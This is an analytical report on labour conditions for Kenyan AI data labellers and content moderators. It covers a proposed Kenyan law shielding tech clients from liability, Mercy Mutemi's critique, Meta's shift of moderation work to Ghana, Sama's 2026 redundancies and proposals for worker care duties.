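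TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents this clause as regulation of contractors, while Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* stresses the protection it gives their clients. Both readings are reasonable. The clause would help a worker who sues Sama, because Sama could no longer point to Meta as the beneficiary. As Spencer West summarises it, the clause does not expressly bar a claim against the client. But if judges read it as making only the contractor responsible, Mutemi's main argument would fail for ordinary employment claims. Constitutional claims might survive, because a statute cannot override the constitution.

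Contractor-only liability could also leave workers with a judgment that the contractor cannot pay. In 2023 Sama told the labour court that keeping the moderators on would strain its finances and affect its 3,000 other staff. The moderators' claims run to billions of shillings. Sama's income also depends on a few large clients. Before announcing its 2026 redundancies, it tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work with Sama, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

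The government says the bill is meant to attract investment. Its sponsor, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot, said that the trade ministry had collected proposals from various industries. According to Kenyans.co.ke, he presented them as changes that businesses had requested so that Kenya would attract more investors. Nation reports that President William Ruto also commented on the moderators' lawsuits in December 2024. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side.

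Mutemi calls the bill "legislative capture", meaning that companies have obtained a law that serves their interests. In August 2025 she campaigned against it in Nairobi with representatives of moderators and data labellers. Kihaki (2024) reports in *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers* that the Kenya Union of Gig Workers had already publicly opposed it. Meta denies lobbying for the bill.

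Cheruiyot's own explanation confirms part of what Mutemi alleges, that businesses helped shape the bill, but it does not show that Meta was one of them. He said the clause concerned the outsourcing sector. Contractors had a motive of their own, since they might well accept more liability to reassure foreign clients.

The timing does not prove a link to the lawsuits either. According to the National Treasury's *Explainer of the Proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), the trade ministry invited proposals on 13 September 2024, a week before the Court of Appeal let the cases against Meta proceed, so the bill as a whole did not begin as a reaction to that judgment. But the outsourcing clause may have come later, and the lawsuits had already been running for two years by September.

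A group of technology workers challenged the bill in the High Court in September 2025. They say in their petition that the Senate passed it unconstitutionally after intense lobbying by technology companies and their outsourcing agents, as the journalist Samson Nderi (2025) reports in *Kenya: Tech workers challenge bill*. The outcome of the challenge and the bill's progress since then are unclear. To become law, the bill would also need the National Assembly's approval and the president's assent.

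## Who gains from this work, and what rules does Mutemi want?

Mutemi describes AI work in Kenya as "a new form of colonization". She told Cockerell that the government and technology companies do not negotiate as equals, although the government presents their dealings as a partnership. Kenyans do dangerous work that trains foreign companies' algorithms, and in her view too little comes back in wages, skills or investment. When the work makes people ill, the burden falls on their families. In 2023 she told ITWeb Africa that the profits go overseas while the young workers who made them end up "jobless and broken".

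The questions about pay, skills, investment and the cost of care are factual, though the evidence on some of them is thin. Deciding whether the result deserves comparison with colonial rule takes a moral judgment.

### What comes back to Kenya

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, carried out with the Data Labelers Association. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of about 21,850 shillings from their main platform or contractor, and men about 26,100. Adjusted for hours, the pay of 94% of the women and 72% of the men was at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living expenses and the costs of self-employment, such as internet access and insurance.

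The survey is small, and the workers volunteered for it while Sama was making people redundant. But its results are consistent with Fairwork's finding that Sama paid more than the legal minimum and less than a living wage. Mutemi is right that the pay is poor, although most of these workers earned at least the legal minimum.

It is harder to say how much profit leaves the country. On the ChatGPT project, labellers took home between 11% and 16% of what OpenAI paid Sama, though some of the rest also stayed in Kenya. These figures exclude OpenAI's gain from a safer chatbot.

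There is some investment, but much of it comes from contractors. Arends reports that the government celebrated a $10 million pledge from ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines, tied to 2,000 jobs, or $5,000 a job. In *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) count at least 12 agreements between technology companies and the Kenyan state since 2023, including work by Microsoft in agriculture. The terms of many of these agreements are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Kenya got a good deal.

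Mutemi complains that companies break the work into small labelling tasks and never teach workers how the AI system functions. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry do not value that experience. The former Sama employee whom Arends calls Grace described herself as "still stagnant" after more than a decade there. According to Owuor, Mutemi has also said that blacklisted moderators had specialised experience. These accounts are compatible if the workers have real skills that only a handful of companies will pay for.

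The harm to families is the least documented part of her argument. Mutemi told Cockerell about a worker who had never told their parents what the job involved and could not explain why working had become impossible. She reasons that a breadwinner's illness hurts everyone who depends on that income, as well as whoever has to provide care. That is plausible, but it rests on her clients' experience, and there are no figures for lost earnings or the cost of treatment.

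Mutemi's comparison with colonialism is about the pattern of trade, in which a poorer country supplies something cheaply and a richer one keeps most of the value. The obvious objection is that colonial rule involved conquest, whereas these workers applied for their jobs and an elected Kenyan government wants the industry. Mutemi would question how free the workers' choice is. She argued on the radio that when companies say they recruit from poor backgrounds, they mean people desperate enough to accept any conditions. The comparison is fair as a description of unequal bargaining, but her proposals do not depend on it, since a worker in a wealthy country could claim the same right to a safe job.

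### The argument about jobs

The government argues that the industry employs people who need work and could employ many more. According to SOMO's *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power*, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot wrote that outsourcing employs thousands and could one day employ millions. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of its trouble in Kenya. He promised the company that "nobody will take you to court again" and said the law had already changed, although the bill to change it had only just been introduced.

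Workers accept part of this argument. Grace said her salary "wasn't really enough but it was something". In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, a worker named Mathenge said it was good to bring in investors to reduce youth unemployment, as long as people had decent conditions. Nine in ten of WageIndicator's respondents were worried about their future, which suggests that losing even a badly paid job does serious harm.

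Mutemi replies that counting jobs is not enough. A job that leaves somebody unable to work again "doesn't look like lifting people out of poverty to me", she told Cockerell. How well this answers the government depends on how many workers fall ill. If one in fifty does, the industry may still leave most families better off, but it almost certainly does not if the rate is anything like the 81% with severe PTSD among the moderators Ian Kanyanya assessed. Nobody has a comparable figure for labellers, many of whom see nothing disturbing, so her reply is much stronger for moderation and for labelling violent or sexual material than for the industry as a whole.

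The government also claims that companies will leave if the law makes them liable. Uber and Bolt gave a similar warning when Kenyan regulators proposed capping the commission that ride-hailing companies take from drivers at 15%, saying the cap would eliminate tens of thousands of economic opportunities, SOMO reports. The government settled on 18% in 2022. Uber went to court, dropped the case and stayed in Kenya. But reviewing videos, unlike driving a taxi in Nairobi, can be done from any office with trained staff and a good connection.

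### Why Meta's moderation work left Kenya

Meta's moderation work did leave. Sama gave it up in January 2023 to concentrate on labelling and also blamed the "current economic climate", according to a report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Majorel took over the work in Nairobi, but TechCabal reported that October that Majorel was also losing Meta's moderation business and would lay off 200 people.

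In April 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian found the operation in Accra, Ghana. About 150 moderators were working there for Teleperformance, Majorel's parent company, according to the investigation as excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta had kept the location secret and refused for months to name the contractor.

Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025) attributes the move to the lawsuits. According to Foxglove, a court ordered the companies to keep the Nairobi moderators' contracts in place, and Meta left Kenya instead of complying. Mutemi holds a similar view, and told SOMO that Meta's message to governments is "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move".

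The work left Kenya during the litigation, which fits Foxglove's account. The same corporate group also got the contract in Ghana, which makes it less likely that Meta was simply unhappy with Majorel. But lower costs or a wider reorganisation could also explain the move, and no internal document or statement from Meta gives litigation as the reason. Foxglove supports the lawsuits and was raising money for a new case in Ghana, so its account needs more evidence than the timing.

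If Mutemi is right about Meta's motive, the government was also right to warn that liability drives work away. Ruto would respond by removing the threat of lawsuits, while Mutemi thinks a country that gives in will keep only the jobs nobody else would accept on those terms.

The workers do not seem to have gained from the move. Foxglove says moderators in Accra slept two to a room, needed a manager's permission to recover after a disturbing video, and depended on bonuses for much of their pay. eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana* reports that Teleperformance told the Guardian it offered strong pay and licensed psychologists. Meta said it took support for reviewers seriously.

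### The redundancies of April 2026

By the time Sama made 1,108 workers redundant in April 2026, it had stopped moderating content for Meta but still labelled data for Meta's AI products (Associated Press, 2026). In late February two Swedish newspapers published interviews with Sama workers who had reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of it showing people having sex and using the toilet. On 16 April Sama announced that Meta had ended the contract.

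In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Meta said it had paused the work while it looked into the newspapers' claims, then ended it because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said it had consistently met those standards and nobody had told it otherwise. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, one of the petitioners in the moderators' lawsuit, thinks Meta actually objected to workers talking. He told the BBC that Meta meant "standards of secrecy". Meta did not address that allegation.

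Grace's account supports a link between the newspaper story and the loss of the contract. She told Arends that managers blamed the story, that Meta emptied the work queues on the night it was published, and that somebody then began looking for the people who had leaked. Her account does not show whether Meta objected to a breach of privacy, to the publicity or to the workers who spoke.

Litigation is a less convincing cause of the redundancies. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, a statement by a campaign group, presents them as Meta walking away after years of court scrutiny. But Motaung had sued almost four years earlier, and Meta had kept buying labelling from Sama throughout. This is modest evidence that lawsuits alone do not drive this work out of Kenya.

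It also supports another of Mutemi's complaints, that the industry can collapse whenever one client leaves. She called this dependence "a very flimsy foundation to build your entire industry on". The Oversight Lab compared reliance on contractors to building on sand, according to HapaKenya, and said that Sama and Meta's decisions had affected nearly 2,000 Kenyan workers. That number looks high, because adding the 260 moderators of 2023 and Majorel's 200 to the 1,108 gives fewer than 1,600, and many of the moderators were not Kenyan.

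### What the petition of 2023 asked for

Mutemi objects to companies offering the work on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, with no proper care, but she does not want Kenya to refuse it. The most detailed proposals for changing those terms come from former ChatGPT labellers, who petitioned the National Assembly in July 2023. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* names Richard Mwaura, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Mwaura and Bill Mulinya among them. Mutemi publicly backed the petition and asked lawmakers to investigate at once. In a similar statement quoted by Truthout, "Mercy Sumbi", apparently Mutemi under another surname, says "we have filed" the petition.

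The petitioners first asked for an inquiry into Sama and similar companies, and into whether the labour ministry had protected young Kenyans working for them. An inquiry would not need a new law, and it could obtain the contracts between clients and contractors, which the moderators' case has so far lacked.

They also wanted a new law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and an amendment to the Employment Act 2007 to protect outsourced workers. The reported wording doesn't specify what that protection would be. An amendment that made the client jointly responsible would advance Mutemi's argument most, and would be close to the opposite of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill.

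Another request in the petition, and probably the most useful, was to amend Kenya's occupational safety law so that exposure to harmful content counts as a hazard of the job. A safety duty can depend on what a person has to look at, so the change would avoid much of the argument about who the employer is. It would also help fill the gap in the safety rules that Justice Ongaya had noticed a month earlier.

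Finally, the petitioners asked parliament to propose withdrawing the licences of companies that contribute to exploitation. This proposal is the most likely to backfire, because it would penalise the contractor, which has an office and staff in Kenya, but barely affect a client with no registered office there. The workers would lose their jobs, which Mutemi says she does not want.

Sama responded that it had left moderation, had not completed its pilot project with OpenAI and did not work on ChatGPT. OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that the work should be done "humanely and willingly" and that it gave contractors its own ethical and wellness standards, but it did not answer the specific allegations. In that statement, OpenAI at least conceded that a client can set conditions for people it does not employ.

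Parliament seems to have done nothing with the petition. The Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 114 petitions from November 2022 to June 2026, and none concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI, Sama or data labelling. Parliament has dealt with similar petitions. A petition to ban TikTok, presented in August 2023, led to a committee report, which the House adopted in February 2026. Delivery riders who work through apps petitioned for legal protection in September 2024, and the House adopted a report on their petition within seven months.

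The tracker includes no reason for the omission. Its numbering has gaps (the 2023 entries skip from 15 to 23, for example), so a petition could have received a number without being listed. The most likely explanation is that nobody formally presented the labellers' petition to the House.

### The Oversight Lab's demands

In November 2026, the Oversight Lab demanded compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of contractors. As Ngugi reports them, these demands are broader than the petition's. The moderators are already seeking compensation in court, so it does not have to wait for parliament. Regulation could take the form of the changes to employment and safety law that the labellers proposed three years earlier.

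The Lab has also used data protection law, asking Kenya's data protection commissioner to investigate after the smart-glasses story, as BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* reports. The commissioner's office has begun an inquiry into the privacy concerns. Mutemi used the same announcement to raise the labellers' lack of occupational health protection and to warn Meta and Sama against retaliation. The commissioner is poorly placed to improve working conditions, though, because the inquiry is about the privacy of the people in the footage.

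### What proper care would require

Suppose a client company hires a Nairobi contractor to label violent and sexual text for a safety classifier. The table divides the duties between them, combining what Mutemi and other campaigners have asked for with details added here to make the example concrete.

| Duty | Contractor | Client company | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest recruitment | Names the client and describes the material in the advertisement; shows samples before anyone resigns or moves country | Allows the contractor to name it and supplies an accurate description | Mutemi objects to hidden clients and wants only willing people to do the work. The samples are illustration. |
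| Exposure limits | Moves each person to other work after four hours; lets anyone skip an item without losing pay | Sets volumes and deadlines that allow for this | Martha Dark of Foxglove proposes limits. The four hours and the right to skip without losing pay are illustration. |
| Psychiatric care | Arranges psychiatrists who do not report to managers | Pays for them separately from the hourly rate | Mutemi asks for an "appropriate level of care". The division of costs is illustration. |
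| Care after employment | Records what each person viewed and tells leavers how to claim | Pays into a fund that continues after the contract ends | Mutemi stresses lasting illness and its cost to families. The fund is illustration. |

Dark models exposure limits on Ireland's, which restrict how much material police officers see when they investigate child abuse, according to eNCA. A former TikTok moderator in Nairobi complained in a letter to TikTok's owner and Majorel that moderators could not opt out of graphic content, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Letting moderators skip items would address that complaint. Independent psychiatrists would address Grace's objection that Sama's counsellors had lunch with senior managers.

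The contractor could not do all this alone. If workers label disturbing text for only four hours of an eight-hour shift, the project needs twice as many people or twice as many days. If the contractor has harmless work for the other four hours, the cost may not rise much. If it has none and pays people to rest, an hour of labelling at OpenAI's old rate would cost $25 instead of $12.50. A contractor that has agreed to a fixed price and a tight deadline will struggle to keep to the four-hour limit, even if the law requires it.

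Care after employment could be cheaper. A project with 36 labellers working 160 hours a month for five months, about the size of the one for ChatGPT, takes 28,800 hours. A charge of $1 an hour would raise $800 for each worker, twice the outpatient cover that Sama described for its moderators, assuming that limit was annual. The charge would add 8% to OpenAI's hourly rate. It would not pay for years of treatment if most of the team fell ill, so the client would still need to be liable for larger claims.

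### When the work can move

A Kenyan safety law would protect people working in Kenya but not the moderators in Accra, at least one of whom had moved there from East Africa. Companies that need speakers of Kenyan or Ethiopian languages can still move the work out of Nairobi, because they can move the speakers too. Sama also has offices in Uganda.

Moving would be less attractive if other countries imposed similar duties, or if the client's home country required the client to meet the same standard wherever its contractors operate. In Ghana, Foxglove is preparing a legal challenge with the lawyer Carla Olympio, who argues that technology companies have the same obligations whether they hire directly or through a contractor. A home-country rule would apply to Meta in the United States or Ireland, where it cannot argue that it has no presence.

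This problem affects compensation less than it affects rules about future work. Moving a contract to Ghana does not undo an injury suffered in Nairobi, and the Kenyan cases have continued since Meta's moderation work left the country. If the moderators win, however, they may need courts abroad to help collect the money from Meta, which says it has no business in Kenya.
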